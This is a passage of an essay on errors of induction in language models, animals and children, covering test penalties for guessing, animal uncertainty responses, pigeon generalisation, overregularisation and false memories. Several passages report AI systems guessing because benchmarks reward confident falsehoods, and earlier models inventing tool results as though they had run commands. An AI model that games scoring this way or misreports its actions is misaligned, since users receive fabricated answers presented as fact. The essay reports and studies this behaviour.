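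The limit does not apply to every subject. For example, a procedure exists that correctly decides every statement in arithmetic with addition but no multiplication. Imamura also notes that the theorem concerns the worst case and does not estimate how often real models err. The errors are not inductive either, because the axioms or the program's text already determine the answers. Still, the theorem shows that even a program that reasons perfectly from complete information must leave some questions unanswered to avoid error.

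### Why tests reward guessing

How often a learner should decline depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses k points. If the learner's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p)k

Answering is better than declining when this is greater than zero, which means that

p > k/(1 + k)

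An examiner who wants answers only when the learner's confidence is above t should therefore choose k so that k/(1 + k) = t. This gives

k = t/(1 − t)

The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75, and 9 points for 0.9. In the September 2025 version of their paper, Kalai and colleagues give the penalty for 0.75 as 2 instead of 3. A penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile at any confidence above two-thirds.

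The learner with 100 questions would expect these scores:

| Lowest confidence at which it answers | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 49 | 48 | 46 | 40 |
| 80% | 65 | 60 | 50 | 20 |
| 60% | 77 | 64 | 38 | −40 |
| 10% | 78 | 56 | 12 | −120 |

The learner does best by answering everything when there is no penalty, but by answering only the 50 questions it is nearly sure of when the penalty is 9.

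Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests of language models. Nine mark each answer as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but they suspect that "I don't know" may score lower on it than a fair answer containing a falsehood. On most of these tests, a model that admits uncertainty and never hallucinates would therefore rank below an otherwise identical model that always guesses. Giving models a search engine does not remove the incentive to guess, because when the search finds nothing useful, guessing still scores better on average than "I don't know".

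They propose adding penalties to the main tests and stating the threshold in the instructions. A single model may then do best under every penalty, because it can adjust to the stated threshold. If the threshold is not stated, a cautious model will do better under some penalties and a bold one under others.

Some exams for people have also penalized wrong answers, including India's entrance exam for engineering colleges and earlier versions of the American SAT. The SAT used to deduct a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five options. By the formula above, answering was worthwhile at any confidence above 0.2, the chance of picking the right option blindly. Blind guessing gained nothing on average, but a student who could rule out even one option still gained by guessing.

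Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, compares language models to guessing schoolchildren, but he thinks shame stops most people from guessing as often as they could. At school he guessed on multiple-choice questions, yet he never wrote "Thomas Edison" when asked to name an inventor he didn't know, although he reckons this would have been right about one time in ten. He remembers only one classmate who bluffed through a whole presentation, and it was excruciating. He thinks a model has no shame, and its training rewards the rare guess that succeeds.

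This explains well why a model might guess on a test with no penalty for mistakes. It fits the first round of training less well, because Alexander assumes that training does not penalize wrong guesses, whereas log loss in that round does penalize confident mistakes. In one of Alexander's examples, "I went out with my friend Mr. ____", a model that put all its confidence in "Smith" would do very badly whenever the name was Jones. A model does best by giving each surname a probability that matches how often it occurs. As with a stranger's birthday, an error comes only when the program picks one of the possibilities and states it.

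Alexander's reason also concerns incentives, not induction. Suppose two students know the same things, and neither knows the answer to a question. If one guesses and the other leaves it blank, only the one who guesses can write something false.

Changing the reward would not remove every error. A learner that is 99 per cent sure of a false generalisation will state it even when the penalty is 9, because penalties discourage only the answers a learner is unsure of.

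### Animals that can skip a question

In *The Uncertain Response in the Bottlenosed Dolphin*, Smith, Schull and colleagues (1995) gave a dolphin a similar choice. They trained it to press one paddle when it heard a tone of 2,100 hertz and another when it heard a lower tone. A third paddle let it skip to an easier trial. The dolphin rarely skipped when the tone was clearly lower, but often did when the tone was close to 2,100 hertz and the dolphin was likely to make a mistake. People who did a similar task behaved in much the same way.

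In *Rhesus Monkeys Know When They Remember*, Hampton (2001) showed each monkey a picture and, after a delay, let it choose to take a memory test on the picture or decline. A right answer earned a peanut, a wrong answer earned nothing, and declining earned a less attractive pellet. On some trials the monkeys had to take the test, and they were less accurate on these than when they had chosen it. They also declined more often when Hampton had not shown them a picture.

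In *Metacognition in the Rat*, Foote and Crystal (2007) had rats classify noises lasting between two and eight seconds as short or long. A right answer earned six food pellets, a wrong answer none, and declining three. To get the most food on average, a rat should answer whenever it is more likely than not to be right (6p > 3, where p is its chance of being right). A 1-point penalty for wrong answers on a test sets the same threshold. The rats declined most often on noises of medium length. On these difficult noises, they were also less accurate when they had to answer than when they chose to.

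Animals can therefore avoid some mistakes by answering less often, but it is less clear that they know they are uncertain. In *The Comparative Study of Metacognition* (2008), Smith, Beran and colleagues showed that a simple associative model could produce the same results. In the model, a rat learns that choosing "short" is rewarded after a two-second noise and that choosing "long" is rewarded after an eight-second one. Each habit weakens as the noise becomes less like the one that established it. Declining always earns three pellets, so the tendency to decline is about equally strong after any noise. After a noise of intermediate length, both habits are weaker than this tendency, so the rat declines.

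The model can also explain why animals do better on the tests they choose to take. The same noise may sound slightly longer or shorter on different occasions. A rat that answers when the noise seems clearly short or long, and declines when it seems in between, avoids many of the trials it would have got wrong, without needing to examine its own knowledge.

Hampton's monkeys are harder to explain in this way because they had to choose before the test pictures appeared, so no difficult picture could prompt them to decline. A defender of the associative account could still say that the monkeys had learned to treat a faint memory as a cue to decline. In *Dissociating Uncertainty Responses and Reinforcement Signals*, Smith, Beran and colleagues (2006) delayed feedback until the end of each block of trials and changed its order, so that a monkey could not easily associate a reward with a particular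 answer. One monkey still declined mainly the difficult trials.

An animal that declines difficult trials makes fewer mistakes under either explanation. But on the associative account, it has learned from earlier trials when to decline and applies this to new ones. Its decisions to decline therefore also depend on induction, and may be wrong when a trial is unlike the earlier ones.

### People who know that they don't know

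People can often judge whether they know something even when they cannot recall it. In *Memory and the Feeling-of-Knowing Experience* (1965), Hart asked people general-knowledge questions. When they could not recall an answer, they predicted whether they would recognise it in a list. Their predictions were better than chance, though often wrong.

People do not seem to need a record of what they are ignorant of to say "I don't know". In *Decisions About Ignorance*, Glucksberg and McCloskey (1981) taught people facts about imaginary characters, including statements that certain things were unknown. They then asked about those things and about others they had never mentioned. People were quicker to say that they did not know when they had heard nothing about something than when they had learned that it was unknown. Glucksberg and McCloskey concluded that people first search their memory for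 anything relevant, can decline at once if they find nothing, and otherwise have to consider whether what they found answers the question.

A learner may fail to decline a question that merely sounds familiar. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015), in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, asked people how well they knew financial terms, some of them invented, such as "annualized credit". The more people thought they knew about finance, the more familiar they claimed to be with the invented terms. This tendency persisted when people were warned that some terms were not real. In another experiment, an easy geography quiz made people feel more knowledgeable, and they then claimed to know more places that do not exist.

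These people seem to have inferred from their general knowledge of a subject that they knew a particular item. This is usually sensible, since someone who knows a lot about finance will recognise most financial terms. Here it was an inductive error about their own knowledge, and it led them to answer when they should have declined.

### Whether language models know when to decline

A language model also needs to be able to tell which of its answers are likely to be wrong. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, asked models from four openly available families how confident they were in their answers. A right answer received a higher rating than a wrong one only about 28 to 36 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random ratings. Taken at face value, the models' ratings were therefore worse than random ones. Stated confidence was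 highest on questions about plausible-sounding things that do not exist, such as a syndrome with a made-up name.

The models did contain better information than their stated confidence conveyed. Mason and Anand also measured how widely each model spread its probabilities over the possible next words, and this measure ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 76 per cent of the time. Kalai and colleagues reproduce results in which GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before later training and less closely afterwards. Some models also have circuits that recognise familiar names. A model may therefore have grounds for declining to answer that are not reflected in its stated confidence.

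Mason and Anand argue that some questions have no response that is right in every case. Their example is "What did Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study conclude about mitochondrial decay?" A model should report the conclusion if the study exists and decline if it does not. But a model given only the question must respond with the same probabilities in both cases. It cannot report the conclusion more than half the time and also decline more than half the time, because the probabilities would add up to more than one.

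The proof treats the model as fixed, but a model trained on text that describes the study would normally differ from one trained on text that does not. The problem therefore arises when the model's training and the question do not settle whether the study exists. Even then, a model that always declined to answer would make no false statement, and its only failure would be not answering in the world where the study exists.

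A second theorem concerns how a model could learn to decline to answer. Suppose a supervisor rewards the model's answers but lacks the time or money to check whether an obscure study is real. The supervisor will reward a true report and a convincing invention equally, so the rewards cannot teach the model to tell them apart. Mason and Anand limit this result to supervisors with these constraints, and it does not cover training on examples that people have carefully verified.

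### Error and abstention in recent models

Companies' own measurements show that error rates can fall substantially without an equal loss of coverage. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart published with GPT-5 in 2025, compares two GPT-5 models with older models on real ChatGPT requests, with web search available.

| Model | Claims that were false | Responses with a major false claim | Correct claims per response |
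|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 Main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

GPT-5 Thinking made about 6 per cent fewer correct claims per response than o3. If every claim was either correct or false, it made about 0.3 false claims per response, compared with about 1.1 for o3. The newer model may have been more cautious, but to explain this difference, caution alone would have had to remove far more false claims than true ones. The older models therefore made more errors than induction makes unavoidable for every learner.

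A model loses no coverage by declining a task it has no means of doing. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, covers prompts that called for abilities the model lacked. Earlier models often invented results as if they had run a command or consulted a database. Mythos Preview usually explained that it did not have the tool and suggested an alternative. It avoided hallucination on 84.8 per cent of these prompts, compared with 26.0 per cent for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. It also avoided hallucination on 93.8 per cent of prompts that referred to a missing attachment or left a blank unfilled.

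Whether to answer is a harder choice in factual recall, because a guess may be right. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports the model's results on AA-Omniscience, a test of knowledge in 41 subjects that the model takes without searching the web. The score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so each wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and each abstention counts as zero.

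Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57, so it got at most 21.5 per cent of the questions wrong. Its error rate was that high only if it declined no questions and got 78.5 per cent right. Its predecessor, Mythos 5, scored slightly higher, but the difference was within the margin of error. All other Claude models scored lower.

Mythos 5.1 declined less often than its predecessor and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. The two models' scores were similar, so the extra right and wrong answers must have roughly cancelled out. With a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, a model that guesses with a 50 per cent chance of being right scores the same on average as one that declines. With a penalty of 9 points, the extra wrong answers would have outweighed the extra right ones, and Mythos 5.1 would have scored clearly below its predecessor.

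## Overgeneralisation in children and animals

A language model that invents a stranger's birthday has no pattern to go by. Children and animals also make mistakes when there is a real pattern, by applying it to cases it doesn't fit.

In 1956 the psychologists Norman Guttman and Harry Kalish measured how far pigeons generalise from one colour to others. They trained each pigeon to peck a disc of a single colour, such as a yellowish green with a wavelength of 550 nanometres, by occasionally rewarding its pecks with food. Then they stopped the food and showed the disc in other colours as well. The pigeons pecked most at the colour from their training, less at similar colours and very little at dissimilar ones. Psychologists call this decline a generalisation gradient.

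A pigeon that pecks at a slightly different green may be unable to see the difference, which would be a limit of its eyes and not an error of induction. Honig and Urcuioli, who reviewed the next 25 years of this research, discuss how the slope of the gradient relates to how well pigeons can tell colours apart. But animals also respond to things they can tell are different, as Cheng (2000) notes in *Shepard's Universal Law Supported by Honeybees in Spatial Generalization*. They are then generalising, which is usually sensible. No two berries are exactly alike, so a bird that ate only exact copies of berries it had already tried would starve, although one that ate every berry would sooner or later poison itself.

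### Shepard's law

Shepard (1987), in *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science*, proposed that gradients have roughly the same shape whatever the species or the task:

probability of generalising = e<sup>−kd</sup>

Here d is how different the new thing seems to the learner, and k sets how fast the probability falls. If one step of difference halves the probability to 50 per cent, the next two steps reduce it to 25 and then 12.5. We cannot measure d in physical units such as nanometres, because an animal may easily see a difference of ten nanometres in one part of the spectrum and miss it in another. Shepard therefore worked out the distances from learners' judgements or confusions, placing colours, shapes or sounds on a map so that those the learners treated as similar lay close together.

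Shepard also explained why the gradient should have this shape. Suppose a bird eats one berry and finds it good:

1. Berries are good over some range of ripeness that includes this one, but the bird does not know how long the range is or where it starts.
2. If the range is s steps long and could equally well start anywhere that includes the first berry, a berry d steps away falls inside it with probability 1 − d/s, or zero if d is greater than s.
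3. The bird does not know s, so it should average over the possible lengths.

If the range is equally likely to be 2, 4 or 8 steps long, the probabilities are as follows.

| Steps from the first berry | Range of 2 | Range of 4 | Range of 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 50% | 75% | 88% | 71% |
| 2 | 0% | 50% | 75% | 42% |
| 3 | 0% | 25% | 63% | 29% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 50% | 17% |
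| 6 | 0% | 0% | 25% | 8% |

The average falls steeply at first and then levels off. Shepard showed that many other assumptions about the possible ranges give a similar curve, often close to exponential. A bird that follows this curve will sometimes eat a bad berry and sometimes refuse a good one, because one good berry does not show where the range ends. Shepard and Kannappan (1990), in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, add that as the learner discovers which other things are good or bad, its gradient should move towards the true probabilities. The errors should then become rarer.

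Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2023), in *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, tested the law on photographs of animals, fruits and vegetables, 120 of each. They asked 2,406 people in the United States questions such as how likely the animal in one picture was to have a certain enzyme if the animal in another had it. The enzyme was made up, so nobody could look up or remember the answer. They analysed the 390,819 answers along with 214,200 existing judgements of how similar the pictures were. An exponential curve fitted both sets better than a straight line, and a much more flexible curve fitted hardly any better than the exponential.

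However, a simple quadratic curve did almost as well, so the results are stronger evidence that the gradient falls steeply and then flattens than that it is exactly exponential. For the enzyme question, the curve also accounted for only about half of the variation between pairs of animals and a fifth of that between pairs of vegetables.

Generalisation gradients have the same shape in learners that have little in common internally. In Cheng's experiments, honeybees that had found food at a certain distance and direction from a landmark followed Shepard's law when they searched elsewhere. Gluck (1991), in *Stimulus Generalization and Representation in Adaptive Network Models of Category Learning*, obtained a nearly exponential gradient from a neural network that represents things by their features and pairs of features. Shepard's argument offers a reason for the resemblance, which is that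 both learners have to guess the extent of a category from a few examples.

### Peak shift

Unrewarded examples can shift the generalisation gradient as well as narrow it. In 1959 the psychologist H. M. Hanson gave pigeons food for pecking at light of 550 nanometres but none for pecking at a slightly longer wavelength, such as 560. In a later test, the pigeons pecked most at about 540 nanometres, a colour that had never brought them food. Psychologists call this peak shift.

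Kenneth Spence had suggested an explanation in 1937. Food creates a tendency to respond to a colour, and the absence of food creates a tendency to hold back. Both tendencies spread to similar colours, and the animal's behaviour depends on the difference between them. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this.

| Wavelength (nanometres) | Tendency to peck | Tendency to hold back | Difference |
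|---|---|---|---|
| 520 | 16 | 3 | 13 |
| 530 | 40 | 12 | 28 |
| 540 | 80 | 30 | 50 |
| 550 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 560 | 80 | 75 | 5 |

The pigeon's tendency to peck is strongest at 550 nm, the colour that brought food. But it also learned not to peck at the colour that brought no food, and that reluctance is weaker at 540 nm, which is further away, so it pecks more there. This is a mistake if only 550 nm brings food but a safe choice if every wavelength below 555 nm does, and the pigeon's training fits both rules.

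Peak shift is common in laboratory animals, but in people it can be temporary. In experiments by Livesey and McLaren (2009), people first showed a peak shift and later responded more and more strongly towards one end of the range. The early peak shift was related to being unable to say how the two training examples differed. Livesey and McLaren suggest that people began by judging similarity and, once the test had given them more information, switched to a rule they could put into words. If so, a learner can change its inductive bias, and therefore its mistakes, within one experiment.

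### Pigeons that seem superstitious

In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), Skinner described what looks like a stranger mistake. A machine offered eight hungry pigeons food at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds, whatever they did. Six of them developed a distinct habit. One turned anticlockwise around the cage, another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner, and two swung their heads and bodies from side to side. Skinner explained this by coincidence:

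1. A pigeon happens to be turning when the food arrives.
2. The food makes the pigeon turn more often.
3. It is then more likely to be turning when the food next arrives, which strengthens the habit again.

One pigeon that had started hopping from side to side made more than 10,000 hops after the food stopped. Skinner compared such habits to card players' rituals for changing their luck. On this account, the pigeon made an error of induction, because it behaved as if a few coincidences showed that hopping brings food.

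Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated Skinner's procedure and recorded what four pigeons did in each second between feedings. Soon after eating, the pigeons did various things, such as turning or flapping their wings. As the next feeding approached, they settled into a single activity, which after enough training was nearly always pecking the wall near the food opening. In the first few sessions, three of the four had spent more time with their heads in the food opening than doing anything else. Skinner's explanation implies that this should have become their habit, because it was what they were most often doing when food arrived. Instead, pecking abruptly replaced it. Steele (2019), in *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)*, points out that one pigeon had spent over 90 per cent of its time with its head in the opening for seven sessions,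 and says the result directly contradicts Skinner's account.

Staddon and Simmelhag noted that pigeons already peck at food, so when the passing of time becomes a signal that food is coming, they may start pecking early. The pigeons had learned when to expect food. On one schedule, the gaps between feedings varied but never lasted between 13 and 21 seconds. Two of the pigeons pecked slightly less during part of that stretch, when no food could come.

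Pecking is not universal either. Timberlake and Lucas (1985), in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, fed four pigeons every 15 seconds, as Skinner had. All four behaved almost identically from the first two sessions. They often circled away after eating, then returned to the wall with the food opening, where they bobbed their heads, stepped from side to side and bumped the wall with their breasts, but never pecked it. If coincidence had selected their habits, the pigeons should have differed more. When the researchers moved the food to the middle of a large chamber's floor, pigeons circled around it, much as they do when foraging on the ground. Timberlake and Lucas concluded that frequent food sets off the species' normal ways of looking for food, and that the surroundings help to determine which behaviours appear.

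Coincidence may still play some part. Timberlake and Lucas found that rewards could modify these movements within limits, and Skinner's hopping pigeon began walking instead when he stopped the food a second time and then resumed it. But on the newer explanation, the pigeon correctly expects food and moves as pigeons do when food is near. It need not have concluded that its movements bring the food, so its behaviour may not be evidence of a false generalisation.

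### What a rat blames for its illness

Garcia and Koelling (1966), in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, gave rats flavoured water from a spout that set off a light and a noise whenever they licked it. Some then received an electric shock, while others became ill from a toxin or X-rays. Garcia and Koelling later tested the flavour separately from the light and noise.

| What the rats met in the test | Rats that had received shocks | Rats that had been ill |
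|---|---|---|
| The flavour | Little or no avoidance | Strong avoidance |
| The light and noise | Strong avoidance | Little or no avoidance |

Every rat had met all the signals together, so its experience fitted "the flavour goes with illness" as well as "the light goes with illness", just as the first four cards fitted both "red" and "square". The rats' bias led them to avoid the flavour after illness. After a shock they avoided the light and noise instead, which rules out the explanation that rats simply notice flavours more easily. Garcia (1981) recalls that several journals rejected the paper. He and his colleagues then repeated the experiment using the size and taste of food pellets as signals. Rats avoided pellets by size after shocks and by taste after illness.

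Domjan (2015), in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, points out that the original study had no control groups. Illness might make rats wary of any unfamiliar taste, and shocks might make them wary of any unfamiliar light or sound, even if the rats had not learned to associate the signal with what followed it. Domjan and Van Miller found that both effects occur but are short-lived. They then gave each rat a single trial with either a light or a sweet taste. The rats in the main groups received both a shock and an injection that made them ill, on different days, but only one of these followed the signal. When tested several days later, the rats almost completely avoided the light if a shock had followed it and the taste if illness had followed it. They showed no sign of learning when illness had followed the light or a shock had followed the taste.

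This bias suits wild rats, since bad food causes illness far more often than a flash of light does. In the laboratory, it led rats that X-rays had made ill to avoid the flavour of the water, although the water was harmless. A rat with the opposite bias would have made a different mistake by avoiding the light, which had not caused the illness either.

### How often children say "goed"

Most English verbs form the past tense by adding "-ed", but about 180 do not. Many children use "went" correctly for a time, then sometimes say "goed", and finally return to "went" almost every time. They can't simply be copying their parents, who almost never say "goed".

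In *Overregularization in language acquisition*, Marcus, Pinker and colleagues (1992) measured how common these errors are in 11,521 past tenses of irregular verbs from the everyday speech of 83 children. The median error rate was only 2.5 per cent. Errors never outnumbered correct forms, so the popular idea that children go through a stage of replacing "went" with "goed" is wrong. But the children did use correct forms for an extended period before their first error.

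Marcus (1996), in *Why do children say "breaked"?*, gives average rates for different ages.

| Speakers | Irregular past tenses with a wrong "-ed" |
|---|---|
| Preschool children | 4.2% |
| First-graders | 2.5% |
| Fourth-graders | 1% |
| Adults | about 1 in 25,000 |

A low average can hide uncertainty about particular verbs. A child who gets 950 common past tenses right and half of 50 rarer ones wrong has an error rate of 2.5 per cent overall, but 50 per cent on the rarer verbs. Some children also made the error much more often than the rest, including Abe, a boy whose speech researchers have studied closely. The figures show that overgeneralisation is a small part of what children say, but not that every child always knew the right form.

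### A rule with exceptions, or a single network

Steven Pinker and Alan Prince argued in 1988 that the past tense requires mental rules. Marcus, who also rejects Hinton's comparison between people and language models, developed an explanation of this kind with Pinker and others:

1. The child stores irregular forms such as "went" in memory, one by one.
2. The child also learns a rule: to form the past tense of any verb, add "-ed".
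3. When the child needs a past tense, an irregular form from memory blocks the rule.
4. If the child fails to find one in time, the rule applies and produces "goed".
5. Each time the child hears "went", the memory becomes stronger, so the error gradually disappears.

This explains why correct forms come first. A child who has not yet learned the rule may say "went" or "I go yesterday", but has no reason to say "goed". Children did begin making the error at about the time they began to use "-ed" reliably. Before his first such error, a boy called Adam added "-ed" to only 8 per cent of the regular verbs that needed it, compared with 73 per cent afterwards. The explanation also implies that children should make fewer errors with verbs they hear often. This was true of 18 of the 19 children for whom Marcus could test it, although the average correlation between how often children heard a verb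 and how often they got it wrong was a modest −0.34.

David Rumelhart and James McClelland had proposed the main alternative in 1986. They built a neural network with no rule for the past tense and no separate list of exceptions:

1. The network represents the sound of a verb as a pattern of active units, which have connections to other units that represent the sound of its past tense.
2. Training on a pair such as "walk" and "walked" strengthens the connections that lead from one to the other.
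3. Verbs that sound alike share many of these connections, so training on "glow" and "glowed" also makes "growed" more likely.
4. At first the network learns only a few common verbs, most of them irregular, and gets them right.
5. It then meets many regular verbs, which strengthen the connections for "-ed" so much that it begins to produce errors such as "goed".
6. With more training, it adjusts the connections until the irregular verbs come out right again.

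The network therefore went through the same three stages as children. But Rumelhart and McClelland had introduced most of the regular verbs suddenly. They trained the network on ten verbs, eight of them irregular, and then added 410 others, about four-fifths of them regular. Pinker and Prince objected to this, and to odd results such as "membled" as the past tense of "mail". They also argued that a network given only the sounds of words cannot produce both "rang the bell" and "ringed the city".

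Marcus reports four findings that do not fit such networks. Children's errors did not increase when regular verbs made up a growing share of their vocabulary, and that share rose more slowly once the errors had begun. Children were also no more likely to say "feeled" because they knew "healed" and "peeled", although knowing similar irregular verbs made errors slightly less likely, as "sang" is easier to remember alongside "rang". They seem to make errors about as often with plurals such as "foots" as with past tenses, although a much larger share of nouns than of common verbs is regular. Finally, fewer than a tenth of German nouns form the plural with "-s", yet German speakers use it for names and unfamiliar words, and children often add it to nouns that form the plural differently.

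The evidence from plurals is the weakest of the four. It comes from only ten children, whose average error rate for plurals was 8.5 per cent. This was well above the usual rate for verbs, but the difference was not statistically significant. Defenders of networks replied that averaging over common and rare nouns, and over children of different ages, could hide the effects that networks predict. The lack of a link between errors and vocabulary growth is harder to reconcile with the original network, whose errors depended on a sudden influx of regular verbs.

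Newer networks learn the past tense better, but not necessarily as people do. In *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, Kirov and Cotterell (2018) showed that a network that reads a verb and writes its past tense one sound at a time avoids most of the faults Pinker and Prince had found. In *Are We There Yet?*, Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019) compared networks of this kind with people on invented verbs. The networks' agreement with people varied from one training run to the next, and even the combined runs matched people's choices less well than an older rule-based model did.

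Regular verbs are a poor test of whether a learner uses a rule, because a rule and a comparison with known words usually give the same answer. In *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) chose a less regular part of English, nouns made from adjectives. Adjectives in "-ish" nearly always take "-ness", as in "selfishness", but those in "-ous" can take "-ity" or "-ness", as in "curiosity" and "seriousness". Hofmann and colleagues fitted two simpler models to the training text of GPT-J, an openly available language model. One learned rules, and the other compared each new word with known ones. They then gave invented adjectives to GPT-J and both simpler models.

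The two simpler models predicted GPT-J's answers equally well when the ending was regular, but the one that used comparisons did much better when the ending varied. GPT-J's answers also depended on how often particular words appeared in its training text, even for regular endings, which a general rule would not explain. This is good evidence that GPT-J forms these nouns by analogy, but it does not show how GPT-J or children form past tenses.

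At least two mechanisms can therefore produce errors like "goed". Both involve induction, because both extend a real pattern to a verb that does not follow it, but they differ in what else goes wrong. In Marcus and colleagues' account, the child has usually learned the exception but fails to retrieve it. In the network, learning the regular verbs has temporarily altered the connections the exception depends on. An observer cannot tell from the error alone which of these has happened.

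### Learning to stop without correction

Children recover from these errors although adults rarely correct their grammar. This is puzzling because, as Gold's work shows, a learner that hears only correct sentences may never hear one that proves its rule too broad. Never hearing "goed" does not show a child that it is wrong, because there are countless correct sentences that the child has never heard either.

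Each time a child hears "went", it is evidence against "goed" if the child assumes that each verb has only one past tense. This assumption is an inductive bias, and it is occasionally wrong, since English allows both "dreamed" and "dreamt". A similar bias could help with sentences. Some children say "don't giggle me", on the model of "don't tickle me". If adults always say "don't make me giggle" instead, the child can conclude that "don't giggle me" is not English.

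A child can also learn from a suspicious absence. Suppose the dealer with the sixteen cards now draws a card at random from the yes pile, shows it, puts it back and draws again. All three draws are red squares. The pack contains four red squares, so the examples fit the rule "red and square", but they also fit the rule that all sixteen cards are a yes. If the yes pile contains |h| cards, the probability of any particular series of n draws from it is

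(1/|h|)<sup>n</sup>

For three draws, this is 1 in 64 if the pile has four cards and 1 in 4,096 if it has sixteen. The evidence therefore favours the smaller category by

(16/4)<sup>3</sup> = 4<sup>3</sup> = 64 to 1

Psychologists call this the size principle. Every card drawn fits the larger category too, but if that category were the right one, the draws would probably have included a blue card or a triangle.

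| Number of draws, all red squares | Support for "red and square" over "red" (8 cards) | Support for "red and square" over "every card" (16 cards) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 2 | 4 to 1 | 16 to 1 |
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 64 to 1 |
| 5 | 32 to 1 | 1,024 to 1 |

By Bayes' rule, the learner should multiply these odds by the odds it started with. A learner that began by thinking the larger category 64 times as probable as the smaller one would now consider the two equally likely, and a fourth red square would make the smaller one more probable. This shows how a child could begin with a broad rule and narrow it by hearing only correct sentences.

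The argument works only if the examples come from the category itself. If the dealer picked cards from the whole pack and then said which pile each belonged in, three red squares in the yes pile would fit both rules equally well, and the odds would not change. Children's experience is closer to seeing examples from the category itself, because adults choose their sentences from those that English allows. But adults do not choose at random, because they talk about some things far more than others. A child who took the absence of any sentence as a sign that it was wrong would therefore reject many correct ones.

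Even with random draws, a learner that uses the size principle to avoid overgeneralising will sometimes undergeneralise. If every card is a yes, the chance that three draws are all red squares is (4/16)<sup>3</sup>, or 1 in 64. A learner that then settles on "red and square" will wrongly reject the other twelve cards.

A learner can also keep a broad rule and add exceptions to it. Shalizi, in *The Best-Laid Schemes o' Mice an' Men*, reviews *Induction*, a 1986 book by John Holland and three colleagues that describes learning this way. General rules apply by default, and more specific ones override them, much as "went" overrides "-ed". The book uses such rules to explain how rats learn to predict events, and Shalizi finds the explanation convincing.

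People can also hold on to a bad rule by making exceptions to it. Students who have learned physics for an exam often go back to their earlier ideas about how things move, changing them only where they obviously fail. In the 1960s, the psychologists Loren and Jean Chapman studied clinicians who used inkblot tests to judge whether patients were homosexual. Even very experienced clinicians relied on answers that seemed plausible but had no predictive value, and ignored a few less obvious answers that had some. Laypeople made the same mistakes, but began to learn which answers were predictive once the Chapmans removed the plausible but useless ones from the examples.

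## False memories and false perceptions in people, mice and bees

A child who says "goed" has applied a rule to a verb that doesn't follow it. People also make mistakes about things they have just seen or heard. If induction causes these mistakes too, people must draw inferences when they remember and perceive, as well as when they predict.

### Remembering a word that nobody presented

In 1959 the psychologist James Deese found a simple way to produce false memories. Roediger and McDermott (1995), in *Creating False Memories*, took it up again, and psychologists now use it widely. It works like this:

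1. The experimenter picks a word, such as "sleep", and collects words that people associate with it, such as "bed", "rest" and "awake".
2. People study a list of the associated words, which does not include "sleep" itself.
3. They then recall as many words from the list as they can, in any order.

In Roediger and McDermott's first experiment, which used lists of 12 words, people recalled the missing word 40 per cent of the time. Some lists are more misleading than others. *Data from “A Registered Report Testing the Effect of Sleep on DRM False Memory”* gives rates that Stadler and colleagues measured earlier.

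| Missing word | First four words on the list | How often people recalled the missing word |
|---|---|---|
| Window | door, glass, pane, shade | 65% |
| Sleep | bed, rest, awake, tired | 61% |
| Doctor | nurse, sick, lawyer, medicine | 60% |
| Chair | table, sit, legs, seat | 54% |
| Anger | mad, fear, hate, rage | 49% |

Psychologists take such errors as evidence that memory is reconstructive, meaning that people piece an event together from fragments and fill the gaps with what they know. *False Memory in Alzheimer's Disease* outlines one explanation of the errors. Studying "bed" and the other words on the list brings the related word "sleep" closer to mind, so it comes to mind easily during the test. People then have to judge whether they studied the word or only thought of it, and they sometimes judge wrongly.

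Healthy people make this error too. *How gist and association affect false memory* (2025) describes it as robust across many populations and versions of the test, although it becomes more common with normal ageing. Poor memory alone does not explain it. In the study of sleep, people who had slept recalled more of the words they had studied and more of the missing words, but added fewer other wrong words.

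This error is less obviously inductive, because somebody who remembered the list perfectly would have nothing to infer. But a person who remembers only the theme and some of the words has to judge whether another word that fits was also there. Outside the laboratory, someone who has been talking about beds, dreams and being tired has probably said "sleep" as well, so the inference would usually be right. *How to optimize knowledge construction in the brain* treats false memories as an undesirable consequence of the brain's ability to predict.

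The experimenters built each list around the one word they left out, much as Putnam built each sequence to defeat a particular predictor. Stadler and colleagues tested 36 lists, and all the examples in the table come from the 20 that produced the most false recall. The rates therefore do not show how often people misremember ordinary conversations.

### Bumblebees that mix up two objects

A conjunction error is a false memory that combines parts of two things a learner has encountered. Martin-Ordas and Smulders (2015), in *Merging of long-term memories in an insect*, give the example of someone who studies the words "inside" and "consult" and later falsely recognises "insult". The person may have stored the parts separately and joined them wrongly, or "insult" may feel familiar because both of its parts do.

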